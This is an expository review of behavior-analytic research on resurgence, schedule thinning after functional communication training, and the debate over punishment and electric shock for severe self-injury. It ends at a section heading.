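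Therapists sometimes use punishment because they can't safely withhold the reinforcer. *Resurgence of a target behavior suppressed by a combination of punishment* (2019) found that the old behavior can also resurge after treatment with punishment. This fits the choice theory, because if the old behavior still earns some reinforcement, it may be the only response that does once the alternative stops producing any.

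When the alternative is no longer reinforced, it matters whether the old behavior is still punished. In the zebrafish experiment, the shocks and the food ended at the same time. That makes it a fair model of a treatment that ends completely when the boy changes schools, but not of one where a teacher forgets the card and still punishes the hitting. In the second case, hitting might stay low, but the boy would have no working way to get a break.

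The evidence does not justify promising a family that a punisher will prevent resurgence. It may help in some cases, but experiments have produced conflicting results, and most of the human evidence comes from computer tasks in which people lost points.

### Punishing the new response

An adult can also make the alternative less appealing by punishing it. Fontes, Todorov and Shahan (2018), in *Punishment of an alternative behavior generates resurgence*, reinforced a target response, then extinguished it while reinforcing an alternative. In the last phase, they punished the alternative response with shocks, and the target response returned.

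The choice theory can explain this even when the food continues. In the example above, the card has a value of 44.9 in session 6 and hitting has a value of 15.1. If a punisher halves the card's value, hitting's share rises from 25% to 40%. The effect could also be partly indirect, since an animal that responds less because of shock may earn less food.

A boy who uses a card to ask for 24 breaks an hour will exhaust his teacher, and she may start scolding him for it. If he dislikes being scolded, she is punishing the response that replaced hitting, and he may go back to hitting even though the card still gets him every break he asks for.

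## Thinning the reinforcement of a replacement behavior

A boy who gets a break every time he hands over a card asking for one may stop hitting himself, but he won't get much schoolwork done. His teacher also can't keep granting every request indefinitely. Hagopian, Kuhn and colleagues (2005) point out in *Schedule Thinning Following Communication Training* that people in the community can't always respond to a request immediately, and sometimes can't grant it at all.

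If nobody prepares the boy for this, his first long wait will probably come on a day when his teacher is busy and may give in to his hitting. Therapists therefore thin the schedule on purpose, while they can still watch the effects. Each reduction makes the card less useful, which is the condition that produces resurgence, so each one is a small test for relapse. If the hitting returns, the therapist can keep withholding breaks when he hits and go back to shorter waits.

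### Ways to thin a schedule

The simplest method is to delay the reinforcer. When the boy hands over his card, the therapist says "In a minute" and gives him his break after five seconds, later increasing the delay to ten seconds and then thirty. But during a long delay, he can't easily tell whether the break is still coming or the card has stopped working. If he hits himself just before the break comes, the break may also reinforce the hit.

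With demand fading, the therapist gradually asks for more work before each break. The boy might do one sum before his card gets him a break, then two, then five. This suits a child whose problem behavior gets him out of work. It makes less sense for the girl who hits herself for attention, because her teacher's difficulty is being too busy to respond every time, not getting her to work.

A chained schedule uses one signal for work and another for when a break is available. While a red sheet is on the desk, the boy does sums, and handing over the card earns nothing. When he finishes the required number, the therapist swaps the red sheet for a green one, and he can use the card to get a break. Therapists often combine this with demand fading by raising the number of sums. A boy who works quickly waits less, but one who gets stuck on a sum may never get the green sheet unless someone helps him.

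A multiple schedule also uses signals, but they change on a timer, whatever the child does. In one common version, the therapist moves the boy's card between the green and red halves of a board and grants his requests only while the card is on green. This suits a parent who needs ten minutes to feed a baby.

The therapist can also put the card away when it won't work and bring it back when it will. This prevents a series of failed requests that might teach the boy to stop asking. The method doesn't work for speech, though. While the card is away, the boy can still hit himself, and he needs another way to tell people that he is in pain or has to use the toilet.

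### From one minute of waiting to four

Suppose the boy's therapist uses a multiple schedule in which his card earns reinforcement for 60 seconds on green, then nothing for 60 seconds on red. She wants to extend the red period to 240 seconds, and could do so by adding a minute at a time.

| Seconds on green | Seconds on red | Share of time the card works | Minutes per hour it works | Drop from the previous step |
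|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | 100% | 60 | |
| 60 | 60 | 50% | 30 | 50 points |
| 60 | 120 | 33% | 20 | 17 points |
| 60 | 180 | 25% | 15 | 8 points |
| 60 | 240 | 20% | 12 | 5 points |

Each step adds a minute of waiting, but the early steps cut the card's availability far more than the later ones. That is a good reason to start with a red period of only 15 or 30 seconds, as therapists often do. The length of the wait matters too. The last step removes only three minutes of availability an hour, but the boy has to wait longer than he ever has on this schedule.

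The therapist needs a rule for when to lengthen the red period. In *Resurgence of Severe Challenging Behavior and Schedule Thinning*, therapists generally did so after two sessions in which problem behavior was at least 80% below its rate before treatment. If problem behavior exceeded that limit in at least three sessions and was rising, they went back a step. For a boy who used to hit himself twice a minute, the limit would be four hits in a ten-minute session. That may be acceptable for light slaps, but not for eye-poking.

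Betz and colleagues moved four people straight from 60 seconds on red to 240. All four kept making their requests mainly when requests worked. But two of them showed no problem behavior before or after the change, and the other two showed almost none. The experiment is therefore better evidence that requests can continue after a sudden change than that problem behavior will stay low.

### Why signals help

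Without the board, a boy on the 60/240 schedule who asks at random moments will fail four times out of five. He can only find out whether the card is working by trying it, so he may ask constantly or stop using it. With the board, he can save his requests for green and do something else on red. He also learns that red periods end, and that hitting himself doesn't end them sooner.

A fair test of signals would remove only the colors and keep the timing the same. Behavior analysts call this unsignaled version a mixed schedule. Betz and colleagues used both versions, but problem behavior was too rare in their experiment to show whether signals reduced it.

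Better evidence comes from Fuhrman and colleagues (2016) and Fisher and colleagues (2020), who compared communication training with and without signals and then tested for relapse. *Relative effects of four resurgence-mitigation strategies informed by behavioral momentum theory* reports that the signals reduced resurgence relative to the behavior's rate before treatment. Destructive responses per minute also often stayed low enough to be acceptable in treatment.

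Signals don't remove the risk altogether. When Hanley and colleagues gradually lengthened the red periods in an earlier study, problem behavior stayed low for most of the treatment, but it rose at the final schedule and later fell again.

The signal also has to be one the child can see and the adult will remember to use. In *A Retrospective Consecutive Controlled Case Series Analysis of the Assessment and Treatment*, a report on autistic children who ran away from caregivers, therapists wore a colored card on a lanyard while walking and put a board on the table for seated activities. *Cortical Vision Impairment (CVI)-informed assessment and treatment of challenging behavior* describes Adam, whose family wanted him to eat at mealtimes instead of snacking all day. Because he had a visual impairment, his caregiver held the red and green board up where he could see it.

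If an adult often ignores requests while the board is green, green will stop being a useful signal, and the boy will again have to learn by trial and error when his requests will work.

### Leaner schedules and longer treatment

Therapists might also reduce relapse by changing what happens before the card fails. The equation from behavioral momentum theory predicts less resurgence if the problem behavior produced fewer reinforcers before treatment, if requests produce fewer during treatment, and if treatment lasts longer. In 2018, *Minimizing resurgence of destructive behavior using behavioral momentum theory* tested all three changes together in four autistic children aged 3 to 16.

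Each child went through two versions of treatment, each with its own therapist and colored lights so that the child could tell them apart. In Erica's dense–short version, destructive behavior first earned a favorite item on a variable-interval schedule averaging 5 seconds, and then using her card earned it on the same schedule. In her lean–long version, the average was 23 seconds in both phases, and she had about three times as many treatment sessions. In the final phase, using the card no longer earned reinforcers in either version, although the children still got one occasionally regardless of what they did.

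| Child | Destructive responses per minute after dense–short treatment | After lean–long treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Erica | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Corey | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Jaden | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Derek | 8.3 | 7.8 |

As a proportion of its rate before treatment, destructive behavior was on average 65% lower after the lean–long version. That figure needs care because it depends partly on how high the rate was before treatment. Before treatment, Derek averaged 22 destructive responses a minute on the lean schedule and 7.3 on the dense one. He averaged 7.8 after lean–long treatment, about a third of the earlier rate, and 8.3 after dense–short treatment, which was above the earlier rate. Yet he was hurting himself or others almost as often after lean–long treatment as after dense–short treatment.

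Using proportions makes sense theoretically because momentum theory predicts how well a behavior persists, not how frequent it was to begin with, but injuries depend on the number of blows.

Because the researchers made all three changes at once, they couldn't tell which changes mattered. All four children had also received dense reinforcement before the experiment, so the results don't show what would happen if a therapist used a lean schedule from the start.

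The same group later tested each change separately. *Relative effects of four resurgence-mitigation strategies informed by behavioral momentum theory* combines those experiments with the original one and three new cases. It leaves out three children whose problem behavior hardly returned in either condition and compares the other 21 over the first three sessions after requests stopped working.

| Change | Children with less resurgence, as a proportion of the earlier rate | Children with less resurgence, in responses per minute |
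|---|---|---|
| Fewer reinforcers for problem behavior before treatment | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Fewer reinforcers for requests during treatment | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Longer treatment | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| All three | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

With the first change, the median reduction in resurgence was 67% when measured as a proportion of the earlier rate, but only 10% when measured in responses per minute. With all three changes together, the median reduction was 64% by the first measure and 32% by the second. The combination may still help, but less than the 64% figure suggests.

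Reinforcing requests less often made resurgence worse for two of the three children. Nevin and colleagues (2016) had earlier found less resurgence with the leaner schedule in four autistic boys, though not consistently. Longer treatment helped four children and made things worse for two, and such mixed results don't justify making families wait. The researchers see no reason to delay thinning once the initial treatment works.

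Children whose problem behavior was reinforced less often before treatment, on the lean schedule, averaged 6.3 destructive responses a minute during that phase. A therapist using this approach would have to allow that behavior for an uncertain benefit later. The researchers suggest that the approach may be more suitable for behavior that hurts nobody, such as ripping paper.

### Gradual or abrupt thinning

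Gradual thinning has more steps at which problem behavior can return, even though it seems kinder. A therapist can instead use a terminal-schedule probe, which means trying the final schedule early to see how the child copes.

Suppose the boy's mother wants him to manage without breaks for eight minutes out of ten. After he has coped with a brief red period, the therapist runs one session with a minute of green, eight minutes of red and another minute of green. The therapist notes when his hitting exceeds 20% of its rate before treatment. If that happens after three and a half minutes, she starts the next session with three minutes of red and tries the full eight again later. If it never happens, he may not need further thinning.

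*Resurgence of Severe Challenging Behavior and Schedule Thinning* compares clinical records from 25 courses of treatment that used probes and 13 that used gradual thinning.

| Outcome | Early probe | Gradual thinning |
|---|---|---|
| Problem behavior at least 80% lower at the end | 20 of 25 | 12 of 13 |
| Final red period | 8 minutes or more in 16 of 25 | Under 5 minutes in 9 of 13 |
| Average number of sessions spent thinning | 21 | 25 |

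In 10 of the 25 courses with a probe, the child needed no more thinning afterwards. Gradual thinning didn't make relapses milder either. When problem behavior returned, it rose above the 20% limit at about 70% of the steps with both methods.

These figures probably make early probes look better than they are. Therapists didn't assign the methods at random, and caregivers helped choose the final waiting times, so some children in the gradual group may have had shorter waits because their families asked for less. The researchers also excluded cases in which therapists added something to help with thinning, such as other activities or a penalty, so a child who did badly after a probe and needed such help would not appear in the results.

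Smaller experiments give abrupt thinning some support. In a 2004 comparison by Hagopian and colleagues, moving directly to a lean schedule was faster than gradual thinning and seemed to produce less problem behavior during most of the process. Behaviorist Book Club's *Further Evaluation of a Fixed‐Lean Approach to Facilitate Schedule Thinning* describes a 2025 study by Ramirez and colleagues that started three children with reinforcement available for 60 seconds and unavailable for 240. According to the article, most children manage this, but therapists should have a slower method ready.

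Problem behavior can also rise above its pre-treatment level during the probe. This happened with two of the three treatments that Kranak and colleagues tested in 2022, according to Behaviorist Book Club's *Analysis of terminal schedule probes and schedule thinning effects*. A failed probe still provides useful information if the child throws toys, but if he bangs his head on hard floors, it's probably better to start with short waits, even if thinning takes longer that way.

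### Teaching more than one request

A child who knows several ways to ask might try another one before going back to hitting. Loder-Lafferty, Zangrillo and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Teaching Multiple Responses on Resurgence of Target Behavior*, tested this with four pairs of people being treated for severe problem behavior. One member of each pair learned three ways to make a request, such as handing over a card, touching a card and pressing a talking button. The other learned one way and earned about the same number of reinforcers. Then all requests stopped working for three sessions.

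Problem behavior returned in three of the four people with three requests and two of the four with one. These results are hard to interpret, as the second pair shows. Deavon had one request and Henry had three. In the first session, Deavon showed problem behavior at 4.3 times his rate before treatment, and Henry at 1.4 times his. Over all three sessions, however, the figures were 2.7 for Deavon and 4.5 for Henry.

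None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant, but with four people in each group, only a very large difference could have been. Participants weren't randomly assigned to the groups, since the first person in each pair always learned three requests. Six of the 14 people who qualified for the study left before completing it.

In three of the four pairs, the person with three requests asked more persistently than the person with one. Among those who showed problem behavior, it began after an average of 35 seconds in people with three requests and 12 seconds in people with one. An extra 23 seconds gives a parent little time to react. None of the people with three requests tried all of them before problem behavior began, so a third request may add little.

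Teaching a second request can be useful in case the first becomes unavailable, though Loder-Lafferty and colleagues don't recommend teaching several as a way to prevent relapse. Deavon's electronic device broke after the first session without reinforcement, which left him with no taught way to ask. A paper card would have been a cheap backup.

### Evidence from homes and schools

Behaviorist Book Club reports that Davis and colleagues (2023) found 82 papers on thinning after communication training, covering 401 courses of treatment. Most of this research took place in clinics, and researchers had never tested most versions of the procedures in everyday settings with parents or teachers in charge.

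*My Student Cannot Wait! Teaching Tolerance Following Functional Communication Training* explains to teachers how to use delays, chained schedules and multiple schedules, but it does not test whether they work in schools. *A Meta-Analysis of Functional Communication Training for Young Children with ASD*, which reviews treatment in natural settings, gives delays as its example of thinning. About 62% of the studies in that review tested communication training with no additional components.

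Caregivers ran sessions in 22 of the 25 courses that used early probes, compared with 6 of the 13 courses of gradual thinning, so some of the evidence for early probes comes from parents. But those sessions took place in therapy rooms, with staff who could step in. To find out whether the results last, researchers would need to visit families months later and record how long the child waits, whether anyone still uses the board, and what happens when he hits himself while the board is red.

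## Whether reinforcement is enough for severe problem behavior

People who disagree about whether reinforcement is "enough" are sometimes answering different questions. If a boy slaps his leg over a worksheet, a break card may be all he needs. If he punches himself in the eye, a therapist has to know whether the card will work while punching still gets him a break, whether he will need a penalty for punching even when it gets him nothing, and whether he will still be safe once his teacher grants only some of his requests.

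### Why consecutive cases are better evidence

Suppose a clinic treats 100 children and succeeds with 50. If its staff publish one in five successes and one in fifty failures, journals will contain ten successes and one failure. A reader would conclude that the treatment works 91% of the time. A consecutive case series avoids this bias by including every patient who meets stated conditions, regardless of outcome.

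*Effectiveness of functional communication training with and without extinction and punishment* (Hagopian, Fisher and colleagues, 1998) reported on 21 inpatients with intellectual disabilities and severe problem behavior. One reason for the study was that earlier research on functional communication training (FCT) had few participants and mostly described successes. The main standard was a 90% reduction in problem behavior.

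People usually reach a hospital unit like this after simpler treatment has failed, so the series probably underestimates how well FCT works for milder cases. But these are the right patients for testing whether reinforcement can manage the worst behavior.

### While problem behavior still works

Eleven of the 21 patients tried FCT while their problem behavior continued to earn the same reinforcer as their requests. The reinforcer was attention for six of them, escape for four, and favorite items for one. Problem behavior did not fall by 90% in any of the 11, and in five it stayed the same or got worse.

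This is a harsh test because the new request got these patients nothing that problem behavior didn't already get them. Researchers ran it because, as Kelley (2002) explains, people are unlikely to carry out a treatment perfectly in everyday life, so it's useful to know what happens when problem behavior is still reinforced. But a mother who gives in to one hit in ten is making a much smaller mistake than one who responds to hits and requests in the same way. The results for the 11 patients show what happens without any extinction, which is worse than what happens in most homes where parents are trying to follow a plan.

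The results are much better when children get more reinforcement for requests than for problem behavior. This reduced problem behavior in all seven of Athens and Vollmer's children, at least under the strongest arrangements, and in all four children in *Differential Reinforcement without Extinction*. However, those four children's families had answered community flyers, and the severity of the children's behavior varied. Two were two-year-olds who had never received treatment. A researcher ran every session, and sessions averaged less than ten minutes. So extinction isn't always necessary, but these 11 cases can't show how often therapists on a hospital unit could do without it.

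It would be worth knowing whether reinforcement is enough without extinction, because extinction is sometimes impossible, and autistic people who have experienced it have raised concerns about it. *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention* quotes an activist, Ram, who wrote that extinction can cause trauma and conflicts with research on child development. The article replies that Ram didn't explain the conflict, and that extinction only means withholding a reinforcer that used to follow a behavior. The complaint about missing evidence is fair, but a definition of what the therapist does doesn't answer an objection about what extinction is like for a child who has no other way to make something stop.

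### With extinction, and then with punishment

When Hagopian and colleagues combined FCT with extinction, most patients improved, and problem behavior fell by at least 90% in nearly half of the applications. (An application is one course of treatment, and a patient can have several.) The clinicians then made treatment more practical by asking for more work before each break or making patients wait. These changes made it less effective in about half of the applications. When they combined FCT with punishment, problem behavior fell by at least 90% in all 17 applications, including those with extra work or waiting.

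By the easier standard of an 80% reduction, treatment succeeded in 1 of 10 cases when problem behavior still earned reinforcement, 17 of 31 with extinction, and 17 of 17 with punishment. At first sight, these figures strongly support adding a punisher.

Punishment may fail more often than 17 successes suggest. If it failed in 16% of such cases, there would still be about a 5% chance of 17 successes in a row. The evidence is even weaker if some patients count twice, once before the extra work or waiting and once after.

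A bigger problem is that nobody assigned patients to punishment at random. Clinicians had little reason to add it when teaching a request and using extinction had already worked, so the patients who received it were probably harder to treat. That makes 17 out of 17 more impressive. But by then these patients had probably had more practice making requests and more time to learn that problem behavior got them nothing. Patients whose families refused punishment would not appear in these figures.

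A reversal design can show whether a punisher is reducing a boy's hitting, but not what another month of teaching would have done or whether a better supply of toys would have worked as well.

A later series suggests that the treatment can be strengthened by means other than punishment. In *Functional communication training with and without alternative reinforcement and punishment*, Rooker and colleagues (2013) examined 58 more recent applications and concluded that FCT can be improved by adding other reinforcement, either free or for some other behavior, and by signaling when requests will work. For the boy, this could mean keeping a favorite toy while he waits for his card to work again, and having a red and green board that shows when it will. Rooker and colleagues warn against comparing their results directly with those from 1998, which is sensible because both the patients and the treatments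 had changed.

Reinforcement can also work when people don't have to request it. In 27 consecutive applications, therapists gave reinforcers on a timer to people aged 5 to 33. The treatment was effective in 14 of the 15 applications where other people's responses maintained the problem behavior. Some participants got the reinforcer that had maintained their behavior, and others got a different one.

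### After thinning

The 25 courses of treatment that Briggs and colleagues searched for resurgence came from a series that Greer and colleagues published in 2016. FCT with extinction reduced destructive behavior by an average of 92%. In 22 of the 25 courses (88%), patients could go at least four minutes without having their requests granted while their destructive behavior stayed low. Therapists added other procedures in 7 of the 25 (28%), and the average reduction in those was 96%.

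An average reduction of 92% doesn't show whether most patients met the 90% standard from 1998. If 20 courses had ended with no destructive behavior and the other five with a 60% reduction, the average would also be 92%, and those five patients might still be in danger. The 28% isn't the share who needed punishment, because an added procedure can be harmless, such as giving a child something to do while he waits.

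| Patients | Treatment | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 inpatients | Requests and problem behavior earned the same | 90% reduction | 0 of 11 |
| 1998 inpatients | FCT with extinction | 90% reduction | Nearly half of applications |
| 1998 inpatients | FCT with punishment | 90% reduction | 17 of 17 |
| 2016 series | FCT with extinction and signaled thinning | Four-minute waits with little destructive behavior | 22 of 25 |
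| 2025 series | FCT with extinction and signaled thinning | 80% reduction after thinning | 32 of 38 |

The last row combines the two methods of thinning in *Resurgence of Severe Challenging Behavior and Schedule Thinning*. Its success rate is 84%, compared with 55% for the 1998 inpatients by the same 80% standard. One likely reason is that the newer therapists showed patients when their requests would be granted. In the 2016 series of 25 applications, therapists used signals that changed on a timer in 14, put the card away when requests wouldn't be granted in seven, and used signals that changed when the patient had done enough work in four. In 1998, therapists mostly used delays and increasing demands.

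The patients may also have been easier to treat. Those in the 2016 series were seven and a half years old on average, and a small child is less dangerous than an adult even when both hit equally often. In the 2025 series, escape from work or attention maintained only 13% of the problem behavior treated, compared with 38% for escape in the older summary of 152 people who injured themselves. Having fewer escape cases probably helped, because resurgence occurred in every escape case that Briggs and colleagues examined. The 2025 series also left out patients who needed extra procedures during thinning, so the 84% depends partly on whom the researchers counted.

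Six of the study's 38 applications didn't reach the 80% standard. The researchers saw no obvious difference between those cases and the rest, so a therapist can't yet tell a family whether their child will be one of the exceptions.

Whether a schedule is practical depends on what the child does. Four minutes of waiting at a table, for example, is useful to a parent who is cooking. *A Retrospective Consecutive Controlled Case Series Analysis* describes inpatients who ran away from caregivers, some of whom earned reinforcers for walking within arm's reach of a therapist. One eventually had to walk safely for five minutes to earn a reinforcer, but another got only as far as one minute, which may not be long enough to get a child across a car park.

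Hanley and others have tried to teach children to wait. In skill-based treatment, which grew out of the interview-informed analysis, a child first learns to ask for what he wants. He then learns to respond calmly to "no", such as by saying "okay", and finally learns to do gradually more of what adults ask. He still sometimes gets what he wants immediately, so he can't tell which refusal will lead to a long wait. Hanley and colleagues demonstrated the process with three autistic children in 2014. A study of three children can show that the treatment works, but not how often, and the treatment combines so many components that it is hard to tell which ones matter. To compare it with the series above, researchers would need to report every patient who started, how long each could wait at the end, and how many met the same 80% or 90% standard.

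### Self-injury that produces its own reinforcement

These methods work best when other people provide the reinforcer. But according to *Pre-Treatment Assessments to Identify Treatment Components for an Adolescent*, automatic reinforcement maintains the behavior in about 31% of published cases of self-injury. In these cases the behavior itself produces the reinforcer, as when a girl rubs her eyes hard and sees flashes of light.

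Louis Hagopian, who led the 1998 series, and his colleagues later divided such cases into three subtypes. They based the subtypes on the functional analysis results and on whether the person restrained himself, for example by sitting on his hands or wrapping his arms in his shirt.

| Subtype | What the clinician sees | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Much self-injury when the person is alone with nothing to do, and much less during play | Toys and attention can compete with whatever the self-injury produces |
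| 2 | About as much self-injury during play as when alone | The toys and attention on offer can't compete with it |
| 3 | Self-injury together with self-restraint | The self-injury produces something the person likes and something he tries to avoid |

Reinforcement should work best for Subtype 1. This is unsurprising, because the play condition is itself a short trial of treatment with free toys and attention, and people are classified as Subtype 1 because their self-injury fell during it. The classification is still useful if the response in those few minutes predicts the response over months of treatment. It is less useful for working out what could help someone with Subtype 2. Their self-injury may have continued during play because nothing competes with it, or because the clinician offered the wrong toys.

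In Subtype 3, the person also restrains himself and seems to be trying to stop the self-injury. Hagopian and colleagues suggest that the sensation reinforces the self-injury, while relief from its unpleasant effects reinforces the restraint. Self-restraint can also cause problems, because a boy who sits on his hands all day can't eat or play.

Frank‐Crawford, Hagopian and colleagues (2025), in *Application of the augmented competing stimulus assessment*, looked for better ways for such patients to restrain themselves. For five consecutive patients with Subtype 3, they searched for items that could replace the existing restraint, and taught the patients to use them where necessary. If the boy sits on his hands, for instance, he might be able to hold a cushion instead. Four patients completed the assessment. For each of them, at least one item reduced both self-restraint and self-injury by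 80% or more without getting in the way of playing with toys.

This result is encouraging for what may be the hardest group to treat. But it comes from an assessment, so it doesn't show whether the items still worked months later at home. The researchers enrolled patients in advance, so the one who didn't finish should also be counted, which makes the result four out of five.

### The argument that some people need punishment

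The best argument for keeping punishment available doesn't claim that punishment is generally better. It applies to a particular patient, and it has four premises:

1. Clinicians have tried reinforcement properly.
2. It hasn't reduced the behavior enough.
3. The behavior is too dangerous to leave as it is.
4. A punisher would reduce it.

Clinicians still sometimes reason this way. In the series on running away, therapists tried extinction in two treatments and then replaced it with punishment.

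Trying reinforcement properly takes a lot of work. Someone has to find out what maintains the behavior, choose a request that is easier for the child than hitting, make sure it gets better results than hitting, and learn what the child likes. *A Meta-Analysis of Functional Communication Training for Young Children with ASD* found that only 35.3% of studies in natural settings reported testing children's preferences. If published studies often skip this step or don't report it, a busy school may well claim to have tried reinforcement when it has only offered rewards the child doesn't want, such as stickers.

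On the other hand, a proper trial of reinforcement has to end at some point. A critic like Sidman can probably always suggest one more procedure, and a child who is hitting his eye can't wait while a team tries them all. The team could agree beforehand on what it will try and for how long, so that neither side can later change what counts as having tried everything.

It's also easy to decide too early that reinforcement has failed. Briggs and colleagues found resurgence in 19 courses. In six of these, the behavior became at least as frequent as its pre-treatment average during one or more steps, but it fell again every time. A therapist who had introduced a punisher on the worst day would probably have credited it with the recovery.

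Reinforcement often fails only after thinning, when it is made available less often. Suppose a boy who uses a card to make requests never hits himself when every request is granted, but does when requests are granted for only 12 minutes an hour. Reinforcement is enough to stop the hitting, but he needs an adult who can respond more often. Adding a punisher might let one teacher manage where two would otherwise be needed. A family with no help at home may not be able to add another adult, but a school or hospital might, and it should then weigh using the punisher against the cost of another member of staff.

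Dangerous behavior should be treated quickly. The danger can also rule out extinction, since nobody can ignore a child who is gouging his eyes. Extinction made the biggest difference to the 1998 patients before punishment was added, so the most dangerous behavior may be the hardest to treat by reinforcement alone. But severe problem behavior isn't always an emergency, and a therapist can often prevent injuries while treatment takes effect. Briggs and colleagues recommend padded surfaces, protective equipment, staff who can give first aid, and a rule for ending a session when a patient starts to injure himself. These precautions give a team more time, though some only work for certain behaviors. For example, a helmet won't protect a patient who bites his hands.

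The success in 17 out of 17 cases is the main evidence that a punisher would work. It suggests that the right punisher, combined with a request that works, will reduce the problem behavior quickly and substantially in a hospital. It doesn't show that the reduction will last at home or that anyone can phase out the punisher. Lerman and Vorndran listed phasing out punishment among the field's unsolved problems. Because punishers vary so much, success with a short time-out would not be evidence that a patient needed anything painful.

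Subtype 3 is a further reason to doubt that punishment will work, because these patients appear to find some effects of their self-injury unpleasant and still keep injuring themselves. If the pain comes mostly later, an immediate punisher could still work, since delay weakens punishment. But it would be a mistake to assume that another painful consequence will stop someone who already hurts himself this badly.

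Even if all four premises are true, the argument is incomplete without a comparison of harms. A punisher could reduce the boy's hitting and still be worse for him than wearing a padded glove if it made him terrified of everyone who looked after him. The potential harm depends on the punisher, and painful electric shock is by far the most disputed.

The argument probably succeeds for some patients. In the newer series, FCT with extinction was enough for roughly four in five patients whose behavior other people reinforced, and some of the rest did well once therapists added something else. Nobody can tell from these series how many of the remaining patients needed a punisher, because clinicians decided who got one.

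A randomized trial could test whether reinforcement is enough for severe problem behavior. Researchers would take patients who had not improved enough after an agreed list of reinforcement treatments, then give half of them a mild punisher and the other half more staff, better toys and more teaching for the same number of weeks. The trial would follow the Behavior Analyst Certification Board's recommendation to use reinforcement before punishment, because every patient would already have had reinforcement. It would also need a rule for taking patients out as soon as their injuries got worse.

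## The dispute over aversive treatment

Few behavior analysts would object in principle to trying a short time-out. They object far more to aversive treatment in the narrower sense, meaning punishment with something painful or frightening. The most disputed kind is contingent electric skin shock, which is given as punishment for a specified behavior. Therapists in several places used it in the 1960s. By 2026 only one American institution was known to use it, and the federal government had been trying to end the practice for ten years.

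### From shock to positive behavior support

In the 1960s, children who badly injured themselves often lived in institutions, some of them in restraints all day and night, and few people expected them to improve. Ivar Lovaas, a psychologist at UCLA, used electric shocks on some of these children. Justin Leaf and colleagues, two of whom used to work for Lovaas, defend him in *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention*. They write that he wanted to stop dangerous behavior quickly, and could measure a shock's strength exactly and keep it brief. In the 1970s, his program for young autistic children used spanking instead, then stopped that too by the end of the decade.

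Leaf and colleagues also dispute a critic's claim that Lovaas used shock for repetitive behavior. They say he used it for life-threatening self-injury. But a 1965 paper by Lovaas, Schaeffer and Simmons on using shock to build social behavior supports the critic. It describes shocking five-year-old twins for self-stimulation and tantrums.

Defenders also argue that punishment was rare. Leaf and colleagues give the program's guiding ratio as at least 100 reinforcers for each punisher, but they also quote a description of Lovaas's work as 98% positive reinforcement, or 49 to 1. Neither ratio reflects how much each punisher hurt.

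Organized opposition grew in the 1980s. In their 1986 book *Alternatives to Punishment*, Gary LaVigna and Anne Donnellan described methods based on reinforcement and prevention, and argued that therapists could manage without aversives. In 1989 the National Institutes of Health held a consensus conference on destructive behavior in people with developmental disabilities. Its panel accepted restrictive methods for short periods when the situation required them, but only after review and informed consent, and as part of a treatment that also built up other behavior.

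In 1990, Horner and colleagues went further and called for a technology of "nonaversive" support. By 2002, Carr and colleagues described positive behavior support as an applied science that grew out of behavior analysis and the movement to include disabled people in ordinary life.

Functional analysis and communication training helped therapists give up painful punishment, though its use in published research had begun to fall before either method was established. No trial had shown that the newer methods worked better than shock. In the same decades, campaigners were closing institutions and arguing that disabled people should live like everyone else. Therapists who agreed had a reason to stop using shock even if it worked.

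### How positive behavior support differs

In *A Discussion of Positive Behavior Support and Applied Behavior Analysis*, which covers services in the UK and Ireland, David Stalford and colleagues define positive behavior support as a way of expanding what a person can do and improving the place where they live. It aims to improve quality of life as well as reduce problem behavior. For the boy who hits himself when given worksheets, a team would probably still teach him to use a break card. It would also ask whether the work is too hard, whether the classroom is too loud and whether he has any friends, and it would involve his family and his other teachers.

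The principles of applied behavior analysis apply to shocks as much as to praise, so they can't by themselves rule out a method. The definition of positive behavior support, however, includes values. A British guide to good practice lists "normalization, human rights, and self-determination", and requires that these guide both the choice of methods and the goals.

In practice, behavior analysis and positive behavior support overlap a great deal. Horner and Carr both trained in behavior analysis, and Horner has argued that nobody can practice positive behavior support without it. In a survey, professionals who identified with only one of the two agreed on some core elements but disagreed more about values, research methods and how to deliver services.

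Stalford and colleagues, who are behavior analysts, think the newer approach has lost too much of the older one. They think it concentrates on what happens before a behavior and neglects what follows. It also has no certification, so anyone can claim to be a specialist. Two of the analysts work in such services in Northern Ireland and have often heard of professionals who had to withdraw effective teaching because colleagues considered it manipulative to control consequences. Problem behavior then returned to its earlier level.

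These reports are secondhand and include no numbers, but the problem they describe is plausible. A quieter classroom may not be enough for the boy if hitting still gets him a break and nobody has taught him to ask for one.

### The right to treatment and the wrong of inflicting pain

In 1988 Ron Van Houten published *The Right to Effective Behavioral Treatment* with six colleagues, including Brian Iwata, who had developed the standard functional analysis, and Lovaas. They held that a person has a right to the most effective treatment available. They also proposed judging how restrictive a treatment is by the procedure itself, the time it takes to work, and the harm the person suffers in the meantime.

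Suppose a girl bites her hands 50 times a day. With a gentle treatment that steadily reduces the biting to zero over 100 days, she would bite herself about 2,500 more times, compared with about 50 for a painful treatment that does the same in two days. In Van Houten and colleagues' view, the painful treatment could be the less restrictive of the two, and a therapist who refused to consider it would be putting his own comfort ahead of protecting her from injury.

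The case for shock depends on how long each treatment must last. If the gentle treatment takes ten days, she ends up with 250 bites, and the case for shock is much weaker. If the biting returns whenever the shocks stop, she may need them for years. Applying the right to the most effective treatment requires knowing which treatment that is, and nobody has compared shock directly with the best current alternatives.

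Opponents argue that deliberately hurting someone who hasn't agreed to it and can't leave is wrong even when it helps. Surgeons also hurt people, but they use anesthetics because the pain isn't part of the cure. A shock must hurt to work as a punisher, so the therapist has to intend the pain. When the government first banned the shock devices, Susan Mizner of the ACLU, a civil liberties organization, called them "essentially human cattle prods". She objected to using them to make disabled people comply, and the ACLU pointed out that companies marketed them solely for disabled people.

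Defenders of shock answer that the alternatives can be harmful too. A man who keeps hurting himself despite all efforts to stop him may spend years tied to a bed or heavily sedated, and he probably didn't agree to that either. Opponents who hold that deliberate pain is always wrong can reply that a hospital should find more staff or better equipment. But if that fails, they have to accept, as some do, that the man may lose his sight when a shock could have saved it.

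Some opponents of shock can grant that it would be justified in a rare case and still oppose letting any institution use it, because they think an institution that has the devices will use them on the wrong people or for the wrong things. Sidman made a similar argument when he refused to base the rules on rare cases. This argument depends on how institutions behave, so evidence about how they have used shock could support or weaken it.

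### A report against a ban and a vote for one

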